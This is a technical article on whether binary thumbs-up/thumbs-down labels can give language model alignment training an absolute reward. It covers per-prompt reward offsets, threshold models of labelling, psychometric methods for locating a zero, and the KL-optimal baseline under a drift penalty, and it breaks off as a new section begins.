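# Binary good-or-bad labels as an absolute reward for aligning language models

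## What a good-or-bad label records, and why an absolute reward is wanted

A binary label marks a single response from a language model as good (1) or bad (0). The best-known example is the pair of thumb buttons under a chatbot's answer, but paid annotators, safety classifiers and small checking programs produce the same kind of label. Developers use these labels in alignment training, the stage at which they push a model toward answers that people approve of. Much of that training has instead relied on comparisons, in which a person sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. A comparison ranks the two answers but doesn't show whether either is good. A binary label seems to show this, so the hope is that it can supply an absolute reward, a score whose zero separates good responses from bad ones on every question.

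### Rewards and comparisons

Given a user's prompt x, a language model assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y. Researchers call this assignment the policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives a textbook account of the standard recipe for training it. Developers first teach a model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model, which is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, r(x,y). Finally, they adjust the policy so that its responses score well.

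Pushed hard enough, that last step would drive the policy toward whatever odd text the reward model happens to overrate. So developers charge the policy for drifting away from the reference policy π_ref, the model as it stood before alignment training. They maximise

E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the average E runs over the training prompts and the policy's own responses. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π_ref) over those same responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part, and β sets the price: a response that has become ten times likelier contributes 2.3β to the charge. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from this objective, and Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, still gives it as the general statement of the problem.

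The reward model usually learns from paired data: two responses to the same prompt, plus a verdict on which is better. The Bradley–Terry formula links the verdicts to the rewards:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

A lead of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. The formula dates from 1952 and was first used to rank competitors, such as sports teams. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) states the assumptions behind applying it to language models. Every response has a fixed underlying worth, each annotator adds a personal bias to it and picks the higher total, and the difference between the two biases follows a logistic curve. Under these assumptions, an annotator who is generous to everything adds the same bonus to both responses, so the bonus cancels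 in a comparison, though it would still affect a thumbs-up given to a single response.

The same cancellation happens to the reward itself. Add any amount h(x) to the reward of every response to prompt x:

(r(x,y₁) + h(x)) − (r(x,y₂) + h(x)) = r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)

E[r(x,y) + h(x)] − β · KL = (E[r(x,y)] − β · KL) + h(x)

The first line shows that adding h(x) to the reward changes no comparison between responses to the same prompt. The second line concerns a single prompt, where h(x) is the same whatever the policy does, so the best policy stays the same. Rafailov and colleagues prove both facts and conclude that any reward in the family can be used to find the best policy. We call h(x) the per-prompt offset, and comparisons within a prompt contain no information about it.

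Sun and colleagues describe a chatbot leaderboard that ranked 130 models from more than 1.7 million head-to-head votes. Voters can compare any model with any other, so the votes determine all the scores up to one shared constant. In ordinary reward-model data, by contrast, annotators compare a response to a tax question only with other responses to that question, so every prompt has its own undetermined constant. The network still outputs a number for each response, but the level of its scores on a given prompt depends on how it generalises, and the annotators' judgments don't determine it.

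### When the offset matters

Neither the comparisons nor the best policy depends on h(x), which raises the question of why it matters. Under the objective above, a higher offset doesn't give a prompt more of the model's limited capacity. Averaged over a fixed set of prompts, the offsets add up to a constant that no change to the policy can alter, even when improving the policy on one prompt makes it worse on another. That trade-off depends only on the reward gaps between responses to the same prompt.

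In practice, developers estimate the objective from sampled responses. An offset adds noise to this estimate, so they often remove it. Rafailov and colleagues mention earlier work that shifted rewards to average zero on each prompt to reduce this noise. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm that Song reviews, takes each response's reward and subtracts the mean reward of a group of responses to the same prompt, which cancels any offset.

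The protection fails when the reward is transformed non-linearly. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that any such transformation is sensitive to the offset. One example is log σ(r), which flattens out at high rewards and so gives little credit for improving an answer that is already good. An improvement from 0 to 1 gains 0.38 on this curve. If the prompt has an offset of 4, the same improvement runs from 4 to 5 and gains 0.011, about 33 times less. The offset then steers limited capacity toward prompts with low offsets. Wang and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the reward of a chosen reference response before applying the curve.

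Offsets that vary by prompt also distort averages over prompts. Suppose a reward model has an offset of 3 on coding prompts and 0 on poetry prompts, with responses otherwise equal. If coding grows from half of a product's traffic to four-fifths, the mean reward rises from 1.5 to 2.4 even though no answer has improved.

Unpaired data label each response separately, so the offset enters the training loss directly. The simplest model of such a label is P(good) = σ(r(x,y)), where an offset of 2 raises a predicted probability of 50% to 88%. The offset has a similar effect in KTO, a method that trains a policy directly on unpaired labels. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves that, with the method's reference point held fixed, a shift by h(x) can change the values that the loss assigns to responses without changing the best policy or any comparison between responses to the same prompt.

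Developers often make accept-or-reject decisions by scoring responses to many prompts together and keeping the highest-scoring ones as training data. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested this on 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset in which annotators rate responses for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Each prompt had four responses, and six reward models each selected the top 30% of the whole pool, or 454 responses. The selection was then repeated after subtracting from each score the mean score of twelve other responses to the same prompt. This does not affect how responses to the same prompt rank against each other, but it changed between 23% and 50% of the selection. The mean helpfulness of the selected responses fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

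Random selection gives a mean of 2.83 and the unadjusted scores gave 3.20 to 3.33, so the worst-hit model lost about two-thirds or more of its advantage over chance. That model was trained on pairwise preferences, which leave the offset undetermined, but its offsets evidently still carried information about which prompts had good responses. About a quarter of the variation in HelpSteer's ratings lies between prompts, and the loss would be smaller on data where ratings hardly differ between prompts.

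Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also trained matched pairs of small reward models, with and without a term that ties each prompt's mean score to its mean rating. At the larger of two sizes, the model without the term ranked responses within a prompt slightly better (76.1% of pairs against 75.3%) but selected a set rated 0.118 points lower. Choosing between the two by within-prompt accuracy, the usual benchmark, would therefore mean using the worse model for filtering data.

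### Where binary labels come from

Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that unpaired labels are more abundant, cheaper and faster to collect than preferences. A chatbot normally shows one answer, so the user can react only to that one. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) describes the resulting data as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an individual prompt and response, with no need for a second response to the same prompt. *WildReward* (2026) draws its labels more broadly from real users' interactions and fits a reward model to the satisfaction those users express.

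Annotators usually give grades, which a developer then converts to good or bad labels using a threshold. On HelpSteer's scale, a response with a helpfulness rating of 2 is labeled good if the minimum for a good label is 2, but bad if the minimum is 3. Safety classifiers, models that estimate whether a text is harmful, need a threshold too. If one outputs a 30% probability of harm for a reply about mixing household cleaners, the reply passes with a limit of 50% but fails with a limit of 20%.

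Automatic checkers seem to be the most reliable source of good-or-bad labels, but their verdicts can depend on how strict they are. IFEval is a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can verify, such as a minimum number of words, and a response can fail its strict checker but pass its loose one. In mathematics, a program can compare the final answer with a stored solution. This requires a reference answer, as *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) notes, so it doesn't work for most of what people ask a chatbot. Developers can also use the checker's 0/1 correctness labels to train what Lambert describes as an outcome reward model, which predicts the probability that a solution is right.

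Some good-or-bad labels are converted from comparisons and are easy to mistake for absolute judgments. Because the standard research datasets consist of comparisons, Ethayarajh and colleagues split many of the pairs into separate examples and marked every winner good and every loser bad, which they call a naive assumption. The resulting data are unpaired, but each label still records only which answer won. If both answers to a sum are wrong, one of them is still marked good.

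### Three meanings of "absolute"

People who call a binary label absolute may mean only that someone judged the response without seeing another beside it. A thumbs-up is almost by definition absolute in this sense, but we can't infer from that what standard the person applied.

A stronger claim is that the line between good and bad is the same for all prompts. Suppose each response y to a prompt x has an unobserved, graded quality u(x,y), and a labeller calls it "good" when that quality exceeds a threshold t. The claim is that t does not depend on x. This could easily be false, because a reader may accept a mediocre birthday poem but reject an equally mediocre answer about a drug dose. The labels then reflect u(x,y) − t(x), where −t(x) is a per-prompt offset. Wang and colleagues deliberately use a threshold that varies by prompt. For helpfulness, they count a response as good if its reward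 exceeds the 85th percentile of rewards among the base model's own responses to that prompt. About 15% of the base model's responses therefore count as good, even on a prompt the model can barely handle.

The most demanding claim is that distances from the line are comparable, so that a gain of one unit is worth the same on any prompt. Even a perfectly shared line does not guarantee this. Wang and colleagues compare two responses, one with a 99% chance of beating the reference and the other with a 99.9% chance. If the reward is the log-odds of winning, training at one standard setting of the drift penalty multiplies the better response's probability relative to the other by about 10. If the reward is the log of the probability of winning, the factor is 1.01. Both rewards can have the same line and ranking, but the distances are very different.

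Tests of "absolute" rewards do not always separate these claims. *WildReward* measures how often a response with a positive label outranks one with a negative label when the two may come from different prompts, and its model outperforms conventional reward models on this measure. This is evidence for a common ordering across prompts, but it cannot show that distances are comparable, because stretching the scale changes the distances without changing the rankings. The advantage also may not extend to other tests. In the HelpSteer selection test of Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, the same model picked a set with a mean rating of 3.24, inside the range of the six ordinary reward models.

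Training on good-or-bad labels needs a zero point, a reward value that separates responses to encourage from responses to discourage. A thumbs-up is absolute in the sense that someone judged one response alone. It is much less clear whether thousands of these judgements, made by different people on prompts of very different difficulty, establish a zero that means the same thing on every prompt. It is also unclear whether the training methods would preserve such a zero.

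## What binary labels can reveal about quality

The idea that a labeller approves whatever exceeds a threshold needs one refinement before it can describe real labels. People skim, have bad days or know little about the topic, so their impression of a response's latent quality u(x,y) is off by a random error ε. In this threshold model, the labeller marks the response good if

u(x,y) + ε > τ(x, labeller)

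where the acceptability threshold τ may depend on the person as well as the prompt. If the errors follow a logistic curve with spread s, then

P(good) = σ((u − τ)/s)

When s = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry curve with the threshold in place of a second response, so a response at the threshold gets a thumbs-up half the time.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the general version of this model, in which several ordered thresholds divide one scale into categories such as one to five stars. With two categories there is only one threshold, which modellers typically set to zero. This does no harm if the threshold is the same everywhere. If people demand more on some prompts than on others, the score that the model learns will include that variation.

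### What unlimited labels would determine

Suppose a developer could collect endless labels on one response from the same group of people. The developer would then know P(good) exactly, and could solve the formula for what lies inside it:

(u − τ)/s = log(P(good) / (1 − P(good)))

The right-hand side is a single number, the log-odds of a good label, while the left-hand side has three unknowns: the quality, the threshold and the noise. Adding 5 to both the quality and the threshold leaves the log-odds unchanged, and so does multiplying all three unknowns by ten. The labels therefore determine only how far the response lies from the threshold, measured in units of the labellers' noise.

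Psychologists have the same problem with questionnaires, where they assume that a graded attitude lies behind each ticked box. Cheng, Yang and Hsu (2025), in *Identifiability of Polychoric Models with Latent Elliptical Distributions*, prove that a broad family of such models has no unique solution, because shifting or stretching the hidden scale together with its thresholds leaves the predicted answers unchanged. A larger sample doesn't help, because no estimator can converge on a quantity that the data don't determine. Researchers often fix the scale by convention, for instance by setting the average hidden score to zero. Cheng and colleagues object that this is unreasonable in a study of how children develop. Setting the average to zero at every age hides the children's growth. Fixing the threshold at zero on every prompt hides differences between prompts in the same way.

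Suppose s = 1 on two prompts. A response to the first has quality 3 and the threshold is 2, while a response to the second has quality 1 and the threshold is 0. Each gets a thumbs-up with probability σ(1) = 0.73, so a reward model that fits the labels perfectly gives both a reward of 1, although their qualities differ by 2. The learned reward is u/s − τ(x)/s, where the second term is a per-prompt offset set by the labellers' threshold. A reward of zero therefore marks the same quality on every prompt only if τ is constant.

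For two responses to the same prompt, subtracting one's log-odds of a good label from the other's cancels the threshold and leaves the quality gap in units of noise. Unlike comparisons, labels also show where the responses stand relative to the threshold. If two answers get a thumbs-up from 12% and 27% of readers, most readers reject both. Developers want this information. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes how hard it is to set a trusted acceptance threshold on Bradley–Terry scores, and its method adds "good", "normal" and "bad" labels to comparison data for that reason.

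A threshold τ that varies with the prompt is arguably not a defect if the developer cares only about acceptance. An answer about a drug dose should have to meet a higher standard than a birthday poem, and a reward of zero means that half of readers would accept the response in either case. But τ also reflects influences that nobody would want in a reward, such as low expectations of chatbots at arithmetic or impatience with long answers. The labels can't separate these from justified strictness, because both affect the formula only through τ.

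Real data also have far fewer labels per response than this thought experiment. A chatbot user clicks once on one response, so a reward model has to estimate P(good) by pooling clicks on responses it treats as similar. The result is an average over different answers, prompts and people, and each person may have a different threshold.

### Why distances depend on noise

Binary labels can show how far a response is from the threshold only if labellers are inconsistent. A labeller who never made an error would give a thumbs-up to every response above the threshold and a thumbs-down to every response below it. A response 0.1 above the threshold and one 5 above it would then get identical labels, however often the developer asked, because each label would show only the sign of u − τ. With s = 1, the same two responses would get a thumbs-up 52% and 99.3% of the time, so the developer could tell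 them apart.

An automatic checker for maths answers gives nearly noise-free labels. A reward model trained on them still outputs a range of scores, but the size of those scores depends largely on the training set-up. Once the model scores every good response above zero and every bad one below, multiplying all the scores by ten lowers the training loss further. For a good response, the usual loss −log σ(r) is 0.127 at a score of 2 and about two billionths at a score of 20, and no finite score minimises it. Afsharrad and colleagues prove a similar result for graded comparisons. When a model can order all its training examples correctly, the solutions are unbounded unless the developer adds a penalty on large values. The strength of that penalty then determines the gap between the scores of good and bad responses.

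Even with plenty of noise, the distances depend on the shape we assume for it. Suppose one response is labeled good 73% of the time and another 99.3%. If the errors are logistic, the second is five times as far above the threshold as the first. If they follow a bell curve, the other common choice, it is only about four times as far. No number of labels on these two responses could show which assumption is right. Both assumptions give the same order for the responses and the same 50% point. Locating the threshold requires only that errors in either direction be equally likely, which is a weaker assumption than the distances need.

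Finer grades allow a partial check. Suppose readers rate answers as poor, fair or good. On one prompt, 88% rate a response at least fair and 50% rate it good, which gives log-odds of 2 and 0. On another prompt, the figures are 73% and 50%, or log-odds of 1 and 0. Either readers are twice as noisy on the second prompt or their two thresholds are half as far apart. A developer can see that readers judge the two prompts differently, though not which explanation is right. Binary labels have only one threshold, so they give no second figure to compare. Even finer grades would not reveal a case where quality and both thresholds rose by the same amount.

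### The premises behind a shared zero

The argument that binary labels give an absolute reward needs four premises:

1. Quality lies on one scale, so that a poem can be better or worse than a piece of code.
2. Every labeller applies the same threshold to every prompt.
3. The labellers' errors have the same spread everywhere.
4. A label depends only on the response itself, whatever other responses to that prompt the labeller has seen or has in mind.

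If all of this holds, the log-odds of a good label equal (u − τ)/s, with the same τ and s throughout. A reward of zero then corresponds to the same quality on every prompt, and a one-unit difference in reward always corresponds to the same difference in quality.

The conclusion is meaningful only if a single scale of quality applies to all prompts. Suppose people judge poems by charm and dosage answers by accuracy. Each prompt still has responses that half of readers accept, but there is no fact about whether a barely acceptable poem is as good as a barely acceptable dosage answer. A developer can still average the labels to get an acceptance rate, but that rate isn't an average of quality.

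Thresholds that differ between prompts move the zero, as in the example with qualities of 3 and 1. How much this matters depends on the size of the differences. Suppose one response is better by 1 than a response to another prompt, and the difference between the two thresholds follows a bell curve centered on zero. If the standard deviation is 1, the labels will rank the worse response higher about 16% of the time. If it is 0.5, this will happen about 2% of the time. Small variation in thresholds is therefore tolerable for telling excellent answers from terrible ones, but much less so for finer distinctions. How much real people's thresholds vary is an empirical question.

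Disagreement among labellers about the threshold also looks like extra noise in the data, and it makes differences in quality appear smaller. Suppose half the labellers have a threshold of 0 and half a threshold of 4, with s = 1. A response of quality 2 gets a good label half the time, as it would if every labeller had a threshold of 2. A response of quality 3 gets one 61% of the time, compared with 73% if every threshold were 2. If strict experts label the medical prompts while a mixed crowd labels the poems, the two sets of prompts will differ in both threshold and noise.

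Differences in noise between prompts don't move the zero if it is set at 50% approval, because a response at the threshold has a 50% chance of a good label whatever the value of s. They do distort distances from the threshold. A response 2 units above it gets a good label 88% of the time if s = 1 and 62% of the time if s = 4. The zero also shifts between prompts if a developer sets it at a different approval rate. If the developer wants to encourage only responses that at least 80% of people approve of, the zero is 1.4 times s above the threshold, which is 1.4 units of quality on the prompt with s = 1 and 5.5 on the prompt with s = 4, even though both prompts have the same threshold.

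Noise can also differ between responses to the same prompt. In his 1952 lecture *The Measurement of Value*, the psychologist Louis Thurstone expected an ambiguous item to produce more scattered reactions than a clear one. Suppose a plain answer is on average 1 above the threshold with s = 1, and a jokey answer is 2 above it with s = 4. The plain answer gets more thumbs-up, 73% against 62%. But if readers compared the two directly, and their errors were symmetric and independent, a narrow majority would pick the jokey answer. Binary labels and comparisons can therefore rank two responses in opposite orders even when both answer the same prompt.

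The premise about alternatives fails when labellers grade on a curve. Suppose someone reads four responses to each prompt and approves of the best two. If the qualities are 5, 6, 7 and 8 on an easy prompt and 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a hard one, the 6 gets a thumbs-down and the 3 gets a thumbs-up. Like labels converted from preference pairs, these labels record only a ranking, because the threshold depends on the alternatives. A table in *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) lists absolute scoring as an advantage of ratings, but includes inconsistent scales and context effects among their weaknesses. Showing people one response at a time removes the most obvious source of the problem, though they may still compare it with earlier responses they remember.

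### Choosing between probability, log-probability and log-odds

Even if all four premises held, a developer would still have to turn P(good) into a reward. The obvious candidates are the probability p, its logarithm, and its log-odds. All three rise with p, so they rank any set of responses in the same order, even across prompts. However, the same improvement in p can raise each reward by a different amount. The table below compares three improvements, each on a different prompt.

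| Good rate rises | Gain in probability | Gain in log-probability | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| from 10% to 20% (hard prompt) | 0.10 | **0.69** | 0.81 |
| from 50% to 65% (middling prompt) | **0.15** | 0.26 | 0.62 |
| from 90% to 99% (easy prompt) | 0.09 | 0.10 | **2.40** |

If the model could make only one of these improvements, each reward would favour a different one. Log-probability behaves much like log-odds on hard prompts (gains of 0.69 and 0.81) and like plain probability on easy ones (0.10 and 0.09).

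Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, so any increasing transformation of the true reward will do. They therefore propose ordinary binary classifiers as an alternative to Bradley–Terry training. A correct ranking is enough for one important use, sampling several responses to a prompt and keeping the best. It isn't enough for training a policy on many prompts at once, because the gains in the table then trade off against one another. It also isn't enough under a drift penalty, because the size of the reward gap determines how strongly the policy should favour the better response.

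Each candidate suits a different aim. Averaging the probability over prompts gives the expected share of answers that people approve of, a sensible target for a chatbot whose answers matter about equally. Adding up log-probabilities gives the log of the probability that every answer is good, if the labels are independent. This suits a task that fails if any step fails, and it heavily penalises answers that are almost certain to be bad. Log-odds suit someone who trusts the threshold model and wants to maximise quality itself, because under that model they rise linearly with u.

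However, the log-odds reward gives large gains for small improvements near the top of the scale. Raising a good rate from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to the reward, slightly more than the 2.2 from raising it from 10% to 50%, even though the first change prevents nine bad answers in a thousand conversations and the second prevents four hundred. This is defensible if quality still matters after nearly everyone is satisfied, but it depends on the far tail of an assumed noise curve and on rates that are hard to measure. If a response's true good rate is 99%, there is a 37% chance that 100 labels will all be good. If the true rate is 99.9%, the chance is 90%. A developer who sees 100 good labels therefore can't tell which rate is the true one, and the raw log-odds are infinite.

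Plain probability avoids this difficulty. The average of a few 0/1 labels is an unbiased estimate of p, so a developer can train on the labels directly. The other two rewards require a model fitted to the labels, because a single bad label is 0 and its logarithm is minus infinity. The policy is then trained on that model's output, including its errors.

The three rewards also put zero in different places. Probability is zero for a response that nobody accepts, and positive for every other response. Log-probability is zero for a response that everybody accepts, and negative for the rest. Only log-odds are zero at 50% acceptance. A developer can move the other zeros to 50% by subtracting a constant, for instance by using p − 0.5, but that is the developer's choice, and the labels are equally compatible with a zero at 80%.

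### How psychologists located a zero

Thurstone started with the excellence of handwriting. He observed that people asked how good a specimen is must put their judgment into words, and that they "vary tremendously in their use of superlatives". He preferred to show them two specimens and ask which was better. From a full table of such choices he could place every specimen on a scale, but he had to pick its origin and unit arbitrarily. He suggested taking one specimen's average position as zero and the spread of reactions to it as the unit.

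Thurstone still made some use of single judgments. In one study, several hundred men rated how much they liked each of forty foods, using nine short phrases from strong dislike to strong liking. They also chose from sixteen menus. From the ratings alone, Thurstone's group predicted what share of the men would choose each item, and apart from one menu, the 56 predictions were never off by more than 3 or 4 percentage points. The error was 8 points for a choice between roast beef and fried chicken. Nearly everyone liked both and rated them in the top two categories. Thurstone blamed the coarse grouping, and a thumbs-up would be coarser still. The results are encouraging for judgments made one at a time, but they don't show that a given phrase stood for the same amount of liking for desserts as for vegetables, because the men chose desserts only from lists of desserts and vegetables only from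 lists of vegetables.

To find a true zero, Thurstone turned to birthday presents. His group asked several hundred people which of various presents they would rather receive, and also whether they would prefer two presents together, A and B, to a single present C. The second question is what fixes the origin. Suppose that the ordinary comparisons place A at 1, B at 2 and C at 5 on a scale with an arbitrary zero, so that each present's real worth is its scale value plus an unknown constant c. If people are indifferent between A and B together and C alone, then

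(1 + c) + (2 + c) = 5 + c

and c = 2. The presents are really worth 3, 4 and 7. In a comparison of single presents c appears once on each side and cancels. Here it appears twice on the left and once on the right, so it can be solved for.

This method assumes that two presents together are worth the sum of their separate values. Suppose A and B overlap a little, so that together they are worth 6 instead of 7. People will then be indifferent between the pair and a present at 4 on the arbitrary scale, so the equation gives c = 1 and the zero is off by one unit. Thurstone thought that such diminishing returns would hardly be noticeable with four or five objects. He and Lyle Jones published their work on the problem in 1957 as *The Rational Origin for Measuring Subjective Values*.

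A second method used gambles. Shuford, Jones and Bock (1960), in *A Rational Origin Obtained by the Method of Contingent Paired Comparisons*, asked people to choose between lotteries and set the zero at the worth of receiving nothing. Suppose someone is indifferent between a present at 1 on the arbitrary scale and a coin flip between a present at 4 and nothing. Then 1 + c = ½(4 + c), and again c = 2. This method assumes that people weight a present's worth by their chance of getting it, which is quite different from assuming additivity. Shuford and colleagues tested four birthday gifts from the earlier experiment on pairs and concluded that both methods gave the same origin and the same unit. That agreement is good evidence that the zero was not just a product of either assumption. However, the test covered only four gifts, all of which people might plausibly want, and "nothing" is an unusually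 clear reference point for a present.

Böckenholt's *Comparative judgments as an alternative to ratings* (2004) also addresses this problem, for psychological research generally. Two people can make identical choices between items although one likes them all and the other likes none, so comparisons alone mislead researchers studying how individuals differ. The article offers three methods for finding the origin, the point on the scale that separates liking from disliking. All three compare nested statistical models, in which one model is a restricted version of another, to check whether lifting the restriction improves the fit.

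More recent work on feelings takes its zero from direct ratings, which brings it closest to a thumbs-up. *Measuring the intensity of emotions* places pictures on a scale using comparative judgments, which don't determine where zero is. Participants therefore also rated each picture on a numerical scale whose bottom end meant that the picture evoked no pleasure. The researchers used these ratings only to estimate how far the weakest picture was from zero, and took the other distances from the comparisons. The error is small if the weakest picture evokes almost no pleasure, as was nearly always the case in their studies. The method depends on the label "no pleasure", which describes a state that a person can recognise in any picture. Thumb buttons come with no such description of the point between up and down.

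Thurstone's method of pairs doesn't transfer well to chatbots, since two answers to one question largely repeat each other, so having both isn't worth the sum of their separate worths. Gambles transfer better. A developer could ask whether people would rather have a mediocre answer for certain or a coin flip between an excellent answer and no answer. Zero would then be the worth of getting no answer, and a negative reward would mean that no answer was better. An ordinary thumbs-down doesn't distinguish a useless reply from a harmful one. Even this zero would be shared between prompts only by definition, because leaving a question about an overdose unanswered harms the user far more than leaving a request for a limerick unanswered.

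## The labeller's line and the line the best policy uses

A labeller's threshold reflects what people will accept. The training objective has its own threshold, which depends on what the model already does. Under the drift penalty, the best policy makes responses above a certain reward more likely than the reference policy did, and responses below it less likely. For "good" to mean "encourage this", the labeller's threshold must match that reward level, but in general it doesn't.

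### The best policy under a drift penalty

For a single prompt x, the objective is

Σ π(y|x) r(x,y) − β Σ π(y|x) log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

where the sums run over all possible responses. The reward r equals β log e^(r/β), so both sums have the form β Σ π log(…) and combine into one:

−β Σ π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/β)) )

The products π_ref e^(r/β) in the denominator don't add up to 1, so they aren't probabilities. Dividing them by their total Z(x) turns them into a policy:

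Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/β)

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The objective then becomes β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π = π*, so π* is the best policy and its score is β log Z(x). *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to control theory in the 2000s and remarks that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

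Taking logarithms gives the rule for each response:

log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) = (r(x,y) − β log Z(x)) / β

A response should become more likely exactly when its reward exceeds β log Z(x), which we call the KL-optimal baseline. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) notes in its proof of the formula that the full objective is an average of separate problems, one for each prompt. Each prompt therefore has its own Z and baseline.

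The probabilities of all responses to a prompt must add up to 1, so they can't all rise. Even if every response the model gives is excellent, the best policy moves probability from the weaker ones to the stronger ones. If every response is terrible, the least terrible ones gain probability. No single fixed reward level can separate the responses that gain from those that lose on both prompts.

The baseline is a kind of soft maximum. *Alliance of Stochastic Routing and Reinforcement Fusion for Multi-Model Reasoning* (2026) notes that it lies between the average reward under the reference policy and the highest reward available. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, gives its exact distance from the average as β times the KL divergence from the reference policy to the best one. Suppose a prompt has two equally likely responses with rewards 1 and 3. With a heavy drift penalty,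 β = 10, the baseline is 2.05, barely above the average of 2. With β = 1 it is 2.43, and with β = 0.1 it is 2.93, just under the better response's reward. A developer who changes β or starts from a different reference policy therefore moves the line between encouraged and discouraged responses, even if judgements of their quality stay the same.

Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt shifts the baseline by the same amount, so the best policy has a well-defined zero on every prompt, even when the reward comes from comparisons. Responses at that zero should stay exactly as likely as they were before training, whether or not anyone would accept them.

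### When the reward really is 0 or 1

Suppose a program checks each response and the reward is its verdict, 1 for good and 0 for bad. The sum in Z(x) then has only two kinds of term. If the reference policy gives a good response with probability p, which is the prompt's good rate, then

Z(x) = 1 − p + p·e^(1/β)

Dymetman (2026) derives this closed form in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* and notes that rewards with many values don't have one. The table shows the results for β = 1.

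| Good rate before | Baseline | Log-ratio of a good response | Log-ratio of a bad response | Good rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.16 | +0.84 | −0.16 | 23% |
| 50% | 0.62 | +0.38 | −0.62 | 73% |
| 90% | 0.93 | +0.07 | −0.93 | 96% |

If a prompt has both good and bad responses, the baseline lies strictly between 0 and 1. Good responses therefore become more likely and bad ones less likely, and any fixed cut-off between 0 and 1 gives the correct direction of change for every response. This is the best case for binary labels as an absolute reward.

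The size of the change still depends on the prompt. On a hard prompt, with a good rate of 10%, a good response becomes 2.3 times as likely and a bad one 15% less likely. On an easy prompt, with a good rate of 90%, a good response becomes only 1.07 times as likely and a bad one 61% less likely. The gap between the two log-ratios is always 1/β, so the good rate only determines how the policy splits that gap between raising good responses and lowering bad ones. A training method that gives every good label the same upward push will push too hard on easy prompts, too weakly on hard ones, or both.

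The rule also assumes that the policy can represent any distribution over responses, which real networks can't. Dymetman shows how much this can matter with a toy model that produces sequences of three symbols. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are good. Under the formula, all nine should gain probability, but the toy policy can't represent the link between the first and last symbols that makes a sequence good. Even with correct labels and the line in the right place, the optimised policy at β = 0.2 puts 97% of its probability on three of the good sequences. The other six, which held about half of the probability the reference policy gave to good sequences, lose most of theirs. At β = 0.1, a single sequence has 97%.

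Thumbs from users are noisier than a checker's verdicts because users disagree. If a developer treats each click as a reward of 0 or 1, the effective reward is the probability of a thumbs-up. For example, suppose a prompt has two equally likely responses, one that 60% of users approve of and one that 90% approve of. With β = 1, the baseline is 0.76. The first response should become less likely because its effective reward of 0.6 is below the baseline, even though most of its labels are good.

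### When a cut-off turns graded quality into labels

The problem is worse when the real reward is graded but the labels record only whether it exceeds a threshold. In a simple example, there are two prompts, each with two equally likely responses, and β = 1.

| Prompt | Reward | KL-optimal baseline | Best policy | Probability before and after | Label with a cut-off of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
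| Easy | 5 | 5.62 | lower | 50% → 27% | **good** |
| Easy | 6 | 5.62 | raise | 50% → 73% | good |
| Hard | 1 | 2.43 | lower | 50% → 12% | bad |
| Hard | 3 | 2.43 | raise | 50% → 88% | **bad** |

The labels in bold give the wrong training direction. The 5 is acceptable, but the model has a better answer, and the 5 takes up probability that the 6 should have. The 3 is below standard, but it's the best this model can do on that prompt. Absolute labels can therefore train the model in the wrong direction even when the labeller makes no mistake and all four premises behind a shared zero hold.

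Moving the cut-off doesn't help, because it would have to lie between 5 and 6 to get the easy prompt right and between 1 and 3 to get the hard prompt right. If the easy prompt's rewards were 2 and 5 instead, any cut-off between 2 and 3 would get all four directions right. A global cut-off works when responses to the same prompt differ more in reward than prompts differ from one another.

A rough calculation estimates how often the label is wrong in cases between these extremes. Suppose rewards are normally distributed with the same spread on every prompt, and the prompts' average rewards are also normally distributed. Suppose too that a quarter of the total variance lies between prompts, about the share in HelpSteer's ratings. If the drift penalty is heavy, each prompt's baseline is close to its average reward, and a cut-off at the overall median gives the wrong direction for one response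 in six. If half of the variance lies between prompts, the share rises to one in four.

The median has another problem even if all prompts are alike, because the right percentile depends on how far the developer intends to move the model from its starting point, which β controls. If rewards follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, then at β = 1 the baseline is half a unit above the average. Only 31% of responses should become more likely, but a median cut-off labels 50% of responses good. At β = 0.5, the correct share is 16%.

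The harm from a misplaced line depends on where the responses come from. If the model generates them afresh during training, a misplaced line adds only noise, because pushing every sampled response up equally cancels out on average. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, explain why this cancellation fails with recorded data. A log of past conversations contains responses in different proportions from those the current policy would produce, so a wrong baseline biases the training. Thumbs-up data usually come from such logs. Richemond and colleagues also show that their loss with one constant baseline, set to the average over prompts, would recover the best policy if the correct baseline were the same for all prompts.

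### A global median in place of the baseline

Computing Z(x) exactly would mean scoring every possible response to a prompt, so methods for unpaired data have to learn the baseline, assume a value for it or avoid it. *Threshold-Guided Optimization for Visual Generative Models* (Bai, Lei and colleagues, 2026) derives the rule that a sample should become more likely only when its reward exceeds β log Z(x), and then replaces this baseline with one number for the whole dataset.

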